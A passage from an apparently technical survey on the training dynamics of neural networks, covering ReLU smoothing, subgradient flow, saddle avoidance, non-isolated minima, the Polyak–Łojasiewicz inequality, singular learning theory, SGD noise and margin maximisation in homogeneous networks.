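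The effect of smoothing the ReLU depends on where the equilibrium lies. The softplus, log(1 + e^(mz))/m, is a common smooth substitute that differs from the ReLU by at most 0.69/m. Its slope is off by more than 0.1 only where |z| is below 2.2/m. If no example gives a unit an input that close to zero at the equilibrium, the substitution hardly alters the Hessian, but it is also unnecessary because the ReLU network already has a Hessian there.

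On a boundary, the linearisation describes the smoothed network rather than the ReLU network. Suppose a single weight w feeds a ReLU, and the inputs 1 and −1 both have target −1, which a ReLU cannot output. The loss is 1 + |w| + w²/2, with its minimum at the kink w = 0. From w = 1, gradient flow reaches the minimum at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a softplus of sharpness m replaces the ReLU, the Hessian at w = 0 is m/2 + 0.85. Linearisation then gives convergence like e^(−50.85t) for m = 100 and e^(−500.85t) for m = 1,000. These rates hold only within a distance of about 1/m from the minimum and depend almost entirely on the choice of m.

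Smoothing can also remove equilibria. In the two-weight network with the softplus in place of the ReLU, the output weight obeys

db/dt = s(a)(1 − b·s(a)).

Since s(a) is always positive, the smoothed network's only equilibria are perfect fits, whereas every point with a < 0 is an equilibrium of the ReLU network. Starting from (−1, 1), the ReLU network never learns, but the smoothed network does, after about 2,200 units of time for m = 10 and about 24 million for m = 20. As m grows, the smoothed network behaves more like the ReLU network over any fixed training time, but for any fixed m the two eventually reach different parameters from this starting point.

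### Smoothness and scaling

The ReLU's scaling rule, σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any positive c, lets Poggio and colleagues separate the length of the weights from their direction. *Theory IIIb* relies on this rule when it analyses margins and norms, and on smooth activations when it applies the Hartman–Grobman theorem.

No nonlinear activation can be smooth and also satisfy the scaling rule. The rule gives σ(z) = zσ(1) for positive z and σ(z) = |z|σ(−1) for negative z, with σ(0) = 0. If σ is differentiable at zero, the slopes on the two sides, σ(1) and −σ(−1), must be equal. Then σ(z) = σ(1)z everywhere, which makes the network linear. A polynomial network can satisfy the conditions of the local theorem and a ReLU network those of the normalisation argument, but the proof needs one network that satisfies both.

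Power activations are a partial solution. The function max(z, 0)³ has a continuous second derivative, and multiplying z by a positive c multiplies the function by c³. A network built from such units is still homogeneous, so its output is still the product of a length factor and the network's output at normalised weights.

With the output b·max(a, 0)³, gradient flow conserves a² − 3b² instead of a² − b², so the squared length of the first layer grows three times as fast as that of the second. In a network with three layers, the rates are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. The first and second derivatives of max(z, 0)³ are both zero at z = 0, so the Hessian exists there. However, a unit whose input is zero or negative for every example contributes nothing to the Hessian of the data loss. Its weights therefore add neutral directions, which make the equilibrium degenerate. Results for these activations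 also do not automatically apply to the ReLU, which still has to be analysed directly.

### Gradient flow on a loss with kinks

To define gradient flow without smoothing, mathematicians replace the gradient with a set. A ReLU network's loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, so it is differentiable almost everywhere. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) gives the standard definition, due to Francis Clarke. The Clarke subdifferential ∂L(w) consists of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching w, together with all weighted averages of these limits. For the ReLU at zero, the nearby slopes are 0 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval [0, 1]. Where the loss is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

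Gradient flow becomes the differential inclusion

dw/dt ∈ −∂L(w),

which must hold at almost every time. A path that satisfies it is a solution in the sense of Aleksei Filippov, who developed the theory of differential equations with jumps. An equilibrium is a point whose subdifferential contains zero. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) uses the same idea under constraints, where zero must belong to a weighted sum of subdifferentials.

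The averages in Clarke's definition allow a trajectory to slide along a boundary. If the flow on each side pushes towards the boundary, the trajectory follows the average of the two velocities that points along it. Because the loss is continuous, the two gradients differ only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the sliding motion is ordinary gradient flow for the loss restricted to the boundary. This restricted loss is smooth away from other boundaries. The flow can therefore be linearised within the boundary, although the linearisation does not describe how the trajectory reaches the boundary in finite time.

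Averages also make the definition stable under limits. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) takes the limit of a sequence of trajectories whose velocities converge only on average. The limit also satisfies the inclusion because the subdifferential is closed and convex. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* applies a similar argument to discrete steps of shrinking size, and proves that in its setting a solution exists for all time from every starting point.

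Solutions need not be unique. In the two-weight ReLU network at (0, 1), the gradient with respect to a is 0 on the left of the boundary and −1 on the right, so da/dt may take any value between 0 and 1. The weights can stay at this point forever with loss ½, or leave at any moment and converge to the perfect fit near (0.79, 1.27). Software resolves the ambiguity by fixing the slope of the ReLU at zero by convention. If the slope is set to 0, the weights stay, and if it is set to 1, they leave at once.

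*Proximal Flow Inspired Multi-Step Methods* (2025) shows that a one-sided Lipschitz condition is sufficient for uniqueness. The condition limits the speed at which the flow can drive two nearby points apart to a fixed multiple of the distance between them. It holds at a kink that opens upwards, like that of |w|, but fails at (0, 1), where the kink opens downwards. In this small network no trajectory reaches such a point from elsewhere, so random starts avoid the problem. In the modular-addition example, the trajectories that end on the kink are unique, and the same behaviour occurs if the slope at zero is set to 0.

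### Where subgradient methods converge

Practical training takes discrete, noisy steps. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018) proves that every limit point of the stochastic subgradient method is an equilibrium in Clarke's sense, for any locally Lipschitz function whose graph can be defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The square loss of a ReLU network is such a function. The result requires the steps to shrink at a suitable rate and the weights to stay bounded. The second condition excludes the exponential loss on separable data.

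The proof compares the discrete steps with the differential inclusion and shows that the loss falls along the inclusion's solutions until they reach an equilibrium. This decrease follows from the chain rule for smooth functions but fails for some Lipschitz functions. Earlier convergence results did not cover examples such as (1 − max(x, 0))², which is twice the loss of the two-weight ReLU network with b fixed at 1.

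This guarantee is weak, because Clarke equilibria include saddles, points with dead units, and points like (0, 1), from which the loss falls at a nonzero rate in one direction. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) proves a stronger result, but only for generic functions. A network's loss has symmetries and flat valleys that generic functions lack, so it may be one of the special cases the theorem excludes.

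Software can also return a value that is not a subgradient. For example, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) equals z, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at z = 0 if it sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0. The set of weights where this can happen usually has zero volume, but trajectories that slide along a kink stay in that set.

### Avoiding saddles without smoothness

For a smooth loss, the argument that gradient flow almost never converges to a hyperbolic saddle extends to gradient descent and to strict saddles, whose Hessian H has a negative eigenvalue and may also have zero ones. A step of size η multiplies a small displacement from the saddle by I − ηH, so displacements along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue grow. Points that remain near the saddle must therefore lie on a centre-stable manifold, a surface of zero volume tangent to the directions that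 do not grow. It remains to show that the set of starting points that later land on this surface also has zero volume.

Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, extended this argument to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its input is a single number x, and its output is

c + Σⱼ vⱼ max(wⱼx + bⱼ, 0).

The loss is the squared difference from a target function, integrated over an interval of inputs. The integral removes most of the kinks, because a unit that switches within the interval has its kink at a single input, which is a negligible share of the interval. The loss is then twice differentiable almost everywhere, but not at some of its saddles.

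Earlier versions of the theorem required the matrix I − ηH, where η is the step size and H is the Hessian, to be invertible at the saddle. This fails when η times an eigenvalue of H equals 1. The usual fix is to make η small compared with a global bound on the curvature, but neural networks have no such bound. Cheridito and colleagues proved a version that allows the matrix to be singular at the saddle, as long as it is invertible at almost every other point. On each region of weight space that they consider, the determinant of the matrix is a ratio of polynomials in the weights and η, and it equals 1 at η = 0. So for almost every step size, the determinant is zero only on a set of zero volume.

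The other difficulty comes from units that are active at only one endpoint of the interval. A slight change in the weights turns such a unit off completely or turns it on for a short stretch of inputs, and the loss has no Hessian there. Cheridito and colleagues altered the gradient on the side where the unit is off to make it continue smoothly across the boundary. This does no harm because gradient descent never moves a unit that is off, so a trajectory that converges to the saddle must eventually stay on the side where the unit is on, and there the altered and original gradients agree.

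They proved that, if the target is a straight line with nonzero slope, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to these saddles has zero volume for almost every step size. The theorem does not cover saddles with a unit for which wⱼ and bⱼ are both zero, or some saddles at which every unit is either off or active only at an endpoint.

For the target x on [0, 1] and four hidden units, if no unit has both incoming weights equal to zero, the only possible nonzero losses at an equilibrium are 1/12, 1/972 and 1/7,500. The result implies that if gradient descent converges to a loss below 1/972, that loss is zero for almost every start and step size. The theorem does not exclude convergence to a poor local minimum. If all four units are off at the start, they never move, and the network can at best output the constant ½, with a loss of 1/12.

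With a finite training set, the loss has kinks that the integral would average out, so the theorem for this network does not apply directly. The general version of the saddle theorem still covers part of this case. The square loss of a two-layer ReLU network is a polynomial on each cell, so the determinant argument works there too. For almost every step size, gradient descent from a random start therefore has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle inside a cell. Saddles on the boundaries between cells need a separate argument, such as one using the altered gradient that Cheridito and colleagues constructed for their network.

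## What if the minima are not isolated?

Even if the loss is smooth, the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not cover the perfect fits of an overparametrised network, because they are usually not isolated. Local analysis still works if the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the set of perfect fits, but the point on the set where training ends then depends on where it starts. The analysis fails where parts of the set cross.

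### Why perfect fits form a continuum

For a network with one output, fitting N examples imposes N equations on the D weights, so the perfect fits usually form a surface of dimension D − N.

Cooper (2018) proved this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, assuming a smooth activation, distinct inputs and more weights than examples, although the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change.

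The proof uses the gradients gₙ of the N outputs with respect to the weights. Near a perfect fit where these gradients are linearly independent, the other perfect fits form a smooth surface. By Sard's theorem, the set of label vectors that allow a perfect fit with dependent gradients has zero volume, so a tiny change to the labels avoids it. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output ab is (b, a), which is zero only at the origin, where the output is 0. The only exceptional target is therefore 0, for which the perfect fits form the two axes, while for any other target they form a hyperbola.

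At a perfect fit, the Hessian is a multiple of Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, so if the gradients gₙ are linearly independent, it has exactly N positive eigenvalues and D − N zero eigenvalues.

The theorem does not guarantee that a perfect fit exists. Cooper constructs one for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, with an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs to distinct points on a line, then places one unit's threshold just before each point. The first unit sets the output on the first example, the second corrects the output on the second, and so on. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects perfect fits to exist at much smaller widths.

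Symmetries also create continuous families of minima, even when the examples outnumber the weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive c and its outgoing weights by 1/c leaves the output unchanged, as with a and b in the two-weight network. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 such units, every minimum where all the units have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights therefore belongs to a family of dimension at least 100. Two-layer linear networks have more symmetries, because W₂A and A⁻¹W₁ give the same product as W₂ and W₁ for any invertible matrix A.

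### Curvature across the set

A smooth set of minima is normally hyperbolic if the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. The Hessian's zero eigenvalues then correspond exactly to the directions along the set. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives a more general definition, which requires the rates of contraction or expansion across the set to be separated from the rates along it. At a set of minima the rate along the set is zero, so any positive curvature across it is enough.

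Gradient flow that starts close enough to such a set converges to a point in it. *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) shows that the distance to the set falls at least as fast as e^(−κt/2), where κ is the smallest positive Hessian eigenvalue on the nearby part of the set.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe how Φ(w), the point where gradient flow ends, depends on the starting point w. At a minimum, the derivative of Φ is the perpendicular projection onto the directions along the set of minima. To first order, a small displacement from a minimum therefore moves the end point only by the displacement's component along the set.

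The point where training ends can depend on the starting weights. An example is a nonlinear version of the two-weight network with output b·tanh(ax), trained on one example with input 1 and target ½. Gradient flow conserves sinh²(a) − b², and the starting value of this quantity determines the end point.

| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Curvature across the set | Output for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
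| (1, 0) | (1.10, 0.63) | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| (0, 1) | (0.48, 1.12) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.73, 0.80) | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All three runs fit the example and converge exponentially, but they learn different functions. None reaches the shortest perfect fit, which is near (0.70, 0.82). The run from almost zero comes close, with a squared length of 1.178 compared with the minimum of 1.174. In linear regression, starting from zero gives the shortest fit exactly. Normal hyperbolicity is therefore enough for convergence, but not enough to extend the minimum-norm result from linear regression.

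### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Convergence proofs often use an inequality that does not mention the shape of the set. A loss with minimum value 0 satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant μ > 0 in some region if, throughout it,

|∇L(w)|² ≥ 2μL(w).

Boris Polyak used the inequality |∇L|² ≥ 2μL in 1963 to study gradient methods, and Stanisław Łojasiewicz introduced a more general family of inequalities in the same year. Along gradient flow, dL/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ −2μL, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). The square root of the loss falls by at least √(μ/2) for each unit of distance the weights travel, so the whole path is no longer than √(2L(w₀)/μ), where w₀ is the starting point. If the inequality holds in a ball of this radius around w₀, the flow stays in the ball and converges to a point with zero loss, which proves that a perfect fit exists there.

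Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, connect the constant μ to the tangent kernel, the N × N matrix of inner products between the gradients gₙ. For the square loss, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue that this matrix has anywhere in the region. In the two-weight network with target 1, the matrix is the single number a² + b². At the starting point (2, 0) the loss is ½, and a² + b² is at least 1 everywhere within distance 1 of it. We can therefore take μ = 1, which means the flow reaches a perfect fit along a path no longer than 1. It ends near (2.06, 0.49), about 0.49 from the start.

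The inequality does not require the loss to be convex, and here the loss is usually not convex even close to a minimum. If it were convex in a ball around a minimum, the minima in that ball would form a convex set, but a curved valley floor is not convex. In the two-weight network, the Hessian at (1.1, 1.1), just beyond the valley floor, has eigenvalues 2.63 and −0.21, and the negative eigenvalue shows that the loss is not convex there.

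Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that for a loss with continuous second derivatives, the PL inequality near a minimum is equivalent to normal hyperbolicity, which they call the Morse–Bott property. The inequality therefore implies that the nearby minima form a smooth surface. Its advantage over normal hyperbolicity is that we can check it along the whole training path using the tangent kernel, without knowing where the minima are.

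The inequality fails wherever the gradients gₙ are linearly dependent and the labels are unfavourable. For one output, Liu and colleagues estimate by counting parameters that the set where the gradients are dependent has codimension D − N + 1, so its dimension is that much smaller than D. With a million weights and ten thousand examples, the codimension would be 990,001. But the count assumes a generic function, and networks have special structure. For a network with output abc and one example, the count gives isolated points, yet the gradient (bc, ac, ab) vanishes on all three coordinate axes.

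### Where minima cross

In the earlier example of the two-weight network with target 0, linearisation fails at the origin, where the two axes of perfect fits cross, because the Hessian of the loss a²b²/2 is zero there. At any other point (a, 0), the curvature across the axis is a², which is positive.

Gradient flow still conserves a² − b². From (1, 1), both weights equal 1/√(1 + 2t), so they approach the crossing more slowly than any exponential. From (1, 0.99), the flow ends at about (0.14, 0), and b eventually decays like e^(−0.02t). Only starting points with |a| = |b| lead to the crossing, and they have zero area in the plane. But starting points close to those lines can end at minima with arbitrarily small curvature, so no single PL constant works throughout any neighbourhood of the origin.

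By Cooper's theorem, a tiny change to the label removes the crossing, but it barely changes the dynamics. With a target of 0.001, the perfect fits form a smooth hyperbola, and the loss curvature across it falls as low as 0.002. Where the curvature is lowest, a small displacement from the hyperbola takes about 350 units of time to halve. A theorem that holds for almost every data set can therefore be of little use for data sets close to the exceptions.

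Crossings also occur in nonlinear networks that have more units than the task needs. Suppose the labels come from a single unit σ(x), and the network computes a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x) with a smooth activation. The network can fit the data perfectly using both units, with b₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₁ + a₂ = 1. It can also use only the first unit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and any b₂. These two lines of perfect fits meet where a₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 1 and a₂ = 0.

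*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the general pattern for two-layer networks with suitable smooth activations and unlimited data. If the smallest network that fits the data perfectly has r units, the parameter settings that give a perfect fit with r + h units form a connected union of flat pieces, each of dimension at least h.

### Singular learning theory

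Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, replaces the quadratic approximation with a measure of volume. Let V(s) be the volume of the weights whose loss is below s. For small s,

V(s) ≈ c·s^λ·(log(1/s))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. An isolated minimum with positive curvature in all D directions has λ = D/2 and m = 1, but sets of minima can have smaller coefficients.

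*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the formula for λ. A change of variables turns the loss near a minimum into a product of powers u₁^k₁u₂^k₂… and multiplies volumes by u₁^h₁u₂^h₂…, both up to factors that are never zero. Then λ is the smallest (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. For the loss a²b², no change is needed, and both variables give ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2. For x² + y², substituting y = xv gives x²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |x|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected for an isolated minimum in the plane. A smooth valley in the plane has λ = ½ and m = 1, so its low-loss volume differs from that of the crossing in a²b² by a logarithmic factor.

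This logarithm matters at small losses. Within the square where |a| and |b| are at most 1, the weights with loss a²b²/2 below 10⁻⁶ cover an area of about 0.043, compared with 0.006 for a straight valley with loss b²/2. About 39% of the 0.043 lies in the central square of side 0.2, which covers 1% of the larger square. As s shrinks, that 39% rises towards 100%.

A Bayesian model gives more influence to weights that fit the data better, so this volume affects its predictions. According to *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to n examples grows like λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, apart from the contribution of the best possible fit. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) stresses that the degenerate weights determine this behaviour although they have zero volume. But gradient flow does not sample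 weights by volume, and in the two-weight network it almost never ends at the crossing.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, connect the learning coefficient to dynamics by adding noise. They study gradient flow with constant random noise of strength ε, the temperature, on a loss with two separate sets of minima. The barrier between these sets has height h and its lowest crossing is one ordinary saddle. For small ε, the average time to cross from one set to the other is proportional to

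ε^(λ−D/2)·(log(1/ε))^(m−1)·e^(h/ε),

where λ and m belong to the starting set. A smaller λ makes the noise take longer to leave, even if the barrier stays the same. In their two-dimensional example, the minima form a circle and the curvature across it vanishes at one point. This gives the factor ε^(−1/2) log(1/ε), the same powers that λ = ½ and m = 2 would give for crossing axes.

Wang and Zhu are motivated by AI safety. If two sets of minima correspond to different learned behaviours, the formula estimates how long a behaviour persists under further noisy training. They caution that confirming this correspondence requires examining the model's predictions or internal representations as well as its loss. Their proof also assumes periodic weights and noise of equal strength in all directions, whereas the strength of the noise in stochastic gradient descent varies with direction.

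### Noise along the valley floor

With the square loss, the gradient of each example is zero at a perfect fit, so the noise that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gets from using random subsets of the examples disappears there. If the labels are noisy, the noise remains and can move the weights along the set of minima.

Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with two time scales. Noise pushes the weights off the set of minima and curvature pulls them back, so they fluctuate at a distance of order √η from the set, where η is the step size. These fluctuations average to zero in the linearised equation, but the second-order terms have a nonzero average that pushes the weights along the set by an amount of order η² per step. The weights therefore take about 1/η² steps to move visibly along the set, compared with about 1/η steps to reach it.

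Suppose that every training step of the two-weight network with target 1 adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the label. If e is the resulting error of the output, the step changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea, so

a² − b² becomes (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²).

Gradient flow would conserve this difference. Near the valley floor, e² averages close to δ², so with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5 the difference halves about every 27,700 steps. If the weights start at (2, ½), the curvature across the valley falls from 4.25 to about 2.74 in that time. The weights drift towards (1, 1), where the curvature is smallest.

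Li and colleagues prove a general version in the limit of small steps. If the covariance of the noise is proportional to the Hessian, as it is with label noise and one output, the weights move along the set of minima in the direction that lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights follow a random walk along the set, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues. The theorem assumes that the set is smooth and that the Hessian has constant rank on it, so it does not apply where branches of the set cross.

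This drift can change what a network learns. Li and colleagues apply their theorem to a model that is linear in its d inputs, with coefficients uⱼ² − vⱼ². Only κ of the true coefficients are nonzero. Lowering the sum of the eigenvalues favours small absolute coefficients and thus solutions with many zeros. SGD with label noise therefore needs about κ ln d examples, while gradient descent in the lazy regime needs about d. For d = 10,000 and κ = 10, that is roughly 90 examples compared with 10,000, up to constant factors.

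However, noise does not always lead SGD to flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a deep linear network with several outputs and noisy labels. It uses earlier results that, for small η, SGD approximately minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the gradient on a random subset. SGD therefore tends towards the minima of the loss where the gradient fluctuates least. In this model, these are the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output direction.

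For example, consider a two-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs, where the true map is the identity and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The smallest possible sum of Hessian eigenvalues is 8, which SGD attains if both outputs have equal noise. If the noise in the second output is ten times larger, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a sum of 18.7 at the minimum SGD reaches. The fluctuations are then smallest when the second layer has a weight of about 2.67 for the quiet output and 0.84 for the noisy one, because a smaller weight passes less of the noise back to the first layer. At the flattest minimum, both weights can equal 1.

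This is compatible with the theorem of Li and colleagues, because the gradient covariance is not a multiple of the Hessian when label noise is unequal across outputs. With a single output, label noise cannot be unequal, and the drift lowers the curvature.

Xu and colleagues also found that more unequal label noise led to sharper minima in multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to gradient descent on all examples, the sharpening stopped, as expected if noise causes it. Their theory identifies which minima SGD favours when steps are small, but not the path it takes or the time it needs to reach them. In the nonlinear networks, sharpness stopped rising once the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to training runs too short to reach the sharpest minima.

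## What if the loss has no minimum at finite weights?

If a network without bias terms classifies every training example correctly under an exponential-type loss, its weights grow without limit, so there is no minimum to linearise around. The direction of the weights can still converge, and several theorems since 2019 describe the limiting direction.

### Two weights and one example

Take the two-weight network with output ab, a single example with input 1 and label +1, and the loss e^(−ab). The flow is

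da/dt = b·e^(−ab), db/dt = a·e^(−ab).

As with the square loss, a² − b² stays constant. The factor e^(−ab) appears in both equations, so it affects the speed of the weights but not their path. Let τ be a clock that runs at the rate e^(−ab). On this clock the equations are da/dτ = b and db/dτ = a, with the solution

a + b = (a₀ + b₀)e^τ, a − b = (a₀ − b₀)e^(−τ).

If a + b > 0 initially, both weights eventually grow without bound and b/a tends to 1. If a + b < 0, the weights move in the opposite direction, where both are negative and the output is the same. The equations in τ are also the linearisation of the flow at the saddle at the origin, the only equilibrium. The linearisation therefore gives the correct paths at every distance from the saddle, but it predicts exponential growth, while the true weights grow like √(log t).

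To follow the direction alone, let φ be the angle between the weight vector and the line a = b. Since tan φ = (a − b)/(a + b),

dφ/dτ = −sin 2φ.

This equation does not depend on the length of the weights, and it has a hyperbolic equilibrium at φ = 0. The output divided by the squared length of the weights is ½ cos 2φ, whose derivative is −sin 2φ, so the direction moves towards the largest output per unit of squared length. Small angles shrink like e^(−2τ), but τ advances more slowly as the loss falls, so in ordinary time they shrink only like 1/log t.

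This linearisation does not carry over to several training examples. The evolution of the direction then depends on the length of the weights, because that length affects each example's share of the gradient. The quantity that the direction climbs is also a minimum over the examples, and its peak often lies at a kink, where no Hessian exists. For the linear classifier with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), this quantity is min(w₁, 2w₂)/|w|, which peaks at the direction (1, ½), where the two terms are equal.

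### Why the normalised margin grows

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, find a quantity that never decreases, rather than linearising. They assume that the network is homogeneous of some order k, so that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^k. For ReLU networks without bias terms, k is the number of layers. They also assume an exponential-type loss and some regularity, which ReLU networks have. The loss must at some point be low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. For the exponential loss summed over the examples, this means a loss below 1.

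Let qₙ = yₙf(xₙ), which is positive when example n is on the correct side, and let ρ be the length of the whole weight vector w. The normalised margin is the smallest qₙ divided by ρ^k, and it depends only on the direction v = w/ρ. Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version,

γ̃ = log(1/L)/ρ^k,

which differs from the normalised margin by at most (log N)/ρ^k for N examples.

Their proof splits the velocity of the weights into a part along w, which changes the length, and a perpendicular part, which turns the direction. Differentiating f(cw) = c^k f(w) at c = 1 shows that the inner product of w with the gradient of qₙ is kqₙ, so

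ρ dρ/dt = k Σₙ e^(−qₙ)qₙ ≥ k L log(1/L).

The inequality holds because no single term e^(−qₙ) exceeds L, which means that every qₙ is at least log(1/L). The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights:

−dL/dt = (dρ/dt)² + ρ²|dv/dt|².

Combining the two lines gives

d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ k|dv/dt|² / (d(log ρ)/dt).

The right side is never negative, so the smoothed margin never decreases, and it increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. Banburski and colleagues had similarly separated the length of the weights from their direction, but this proof does not assume that a single example dominates the gradient.

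Lyu and Li also find that the loss falls like 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/k)) and the size of the weights, ρ, grows like (log t)^(1/k). These rates match those of a linear classifier when k = 1 and those of the two-weight network when k = 2. The results also hold for gradient descent if the network is smooth and the steps are small enough.

### What the limit direction satisfies

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest margin that any direction achieves, so it converges. Measured against log ρ instead of time, the last inequality becomes

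d(log γ̃)/d(log ρ) ≥ k|dv/d(log ρ)|².

Since log ρ goes to infinity while log γ̃ has only a finite distance left to rise, there are arbitrarily late moments at which the direction barely turns. Lyu and Li show that the weights at such moments nearly satisfy a set of equations, and that every limit direction, after suitable rescaling, satisfies them exactly:

w = Σₙ λₙ∇qₙ(w), with λₙ ≥ 0, qₙ(w) ≥ 1, and λₙ = 0 unless qₙ(w) = 1.

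These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the shortest w with every qₙ(w) ≥ 1, which is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. For a linear classifier, they are the support-vector conditions and have a single solution. For a network, the problem is usually not convex, so a point can satisfy the conditions without maximising the margin.

A corollary connects this result to linearisation. Expanding the network to first order in its weights at the limit direction gives a linear model, and the shortest weight vector that classifies every example with a margin of at least 1 in this model lies along the limit direction. This comes close to the local minimum-norm claim that Poggio and colleagues made in 2018, and the proof does not need the Hartman–Grobman theorem. But the linear model depends on where training ended, and every KKT direction gives the shortest solution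 of its own linear model. The corollary therefore does not compare end points or support the rest of the 2018 claim, that the limit is independent of the initial conditions.

Lyu and Li's theorem does not settle whether the direction of the weights converges. They construct a smooth homogeneous function, based on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, for which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, show that this cannot happen for homogeneous networks by proving that the path of v has finite length. They make the extra assumption of definability, a condition from logic that rules out endless oscillation. Roughly, any subset of the real line that one can describe with the functions involved must consist of finitely many points and intervals. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy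 this condition, unlike the Mexican hat function.

The proof resembles the Polyak–Łojasiewicz argument, in which the remaining loss limits how far the weights can still travel. Here the remaining increase in the smoothed margin limits how far the direction of the weights can still turn. Earlier inequalities of this type did not cover kinks, exponentials and weights at infinity together, so Ji and Telgarsky proved new ones. They also show that, if the network's gradients are locally Lipschitz, the negative gradient of the loss ends up pointing in the same direction as the weights.

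The limit determines only the direction of the weights, so it determines an input's predicted class only if the limiting network gives that input a nonzero output. The outputs keep growing.

### Limit directions that do not maximise the margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) studies when a KKT direction maximises the margin. One counterexample in the paper has two ReLU units with trainable output weights and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. The first unit starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts inactive on both. The second unit never receives a gradient, so it keeps its starting weights while the first unit grows. After rescaling, the limit has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2 for the first unit and zeros for the second, which gives a squared length of 8.

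Giving each input its own unit would achieve the same margin of 1 with a squared length of about 3.9. The limit is not even a local optimum. Changing the first unit's incoming weights to (0.025, 1.9) keeps the output on the first input at 1 but lowers it to 0.9 on the second. A small contribution from the second unit restores the output to 1, and the squared length falls to about 7.8. The limit still satisfies the KKT conditions because the second unit's output is a product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so when both are zero, the gradient with respect to them is also zero.

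With Gaussian starting weights, training begins in this configuration about 0.6% of the time, counting the cases where the two units swap roles. This particular failure is less likely in a wider network because it requires every other unit to start inactive. The loss of margin can still be large, since the ratio of the limit's length to the shortest possible length grows without bound as the angle between the two inputs approaches 180 degrees.

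If each unit starts active on a different input with a positive output weight, training reaches the better solution instead, contrary to the 2018 claim that the result does not depend on the starting weights. Even runs that reach the worse solution can make different predictions. For the input (0, −1), the first unit is inactive and the second is active, so the output always has the sign of the second unit's starting output weight. Two runs that differ only in that sign converge to the same direction but always put (0, −1) in opposite classes.

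Vardi and colleagues also prove positive results, for networks that classify every training example correctly at some point:

| Network | Limit direction under gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | Global maximum of the margin |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights, if every hidden unit keeps nonzero incoming weights in the limit | Global maximum |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every example in the limit | Local maximum, not always global |
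| Two-layer fully connected ReLU in general | Possibly not even a local maximum |

The conditions in the middle rows concern the limit, so one cannot check them before training. Nonzero weights are not enough for ReLU networks. Vardi and colleagues construct a case in which all four hidden units keep nonzero weights but training still does not reach a local maximum.

Stronger guarantees need assumptions about the data and the initial weights. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. If the classes are linearly separable, and for every input x the data also contain −x with the opposite label, then gradient flow from small weights reaches the global maximum margin at any width. Other KKT directions with smaller margins exist for such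 data, but training from small weights avoids them. However, adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set can make the flow converge to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

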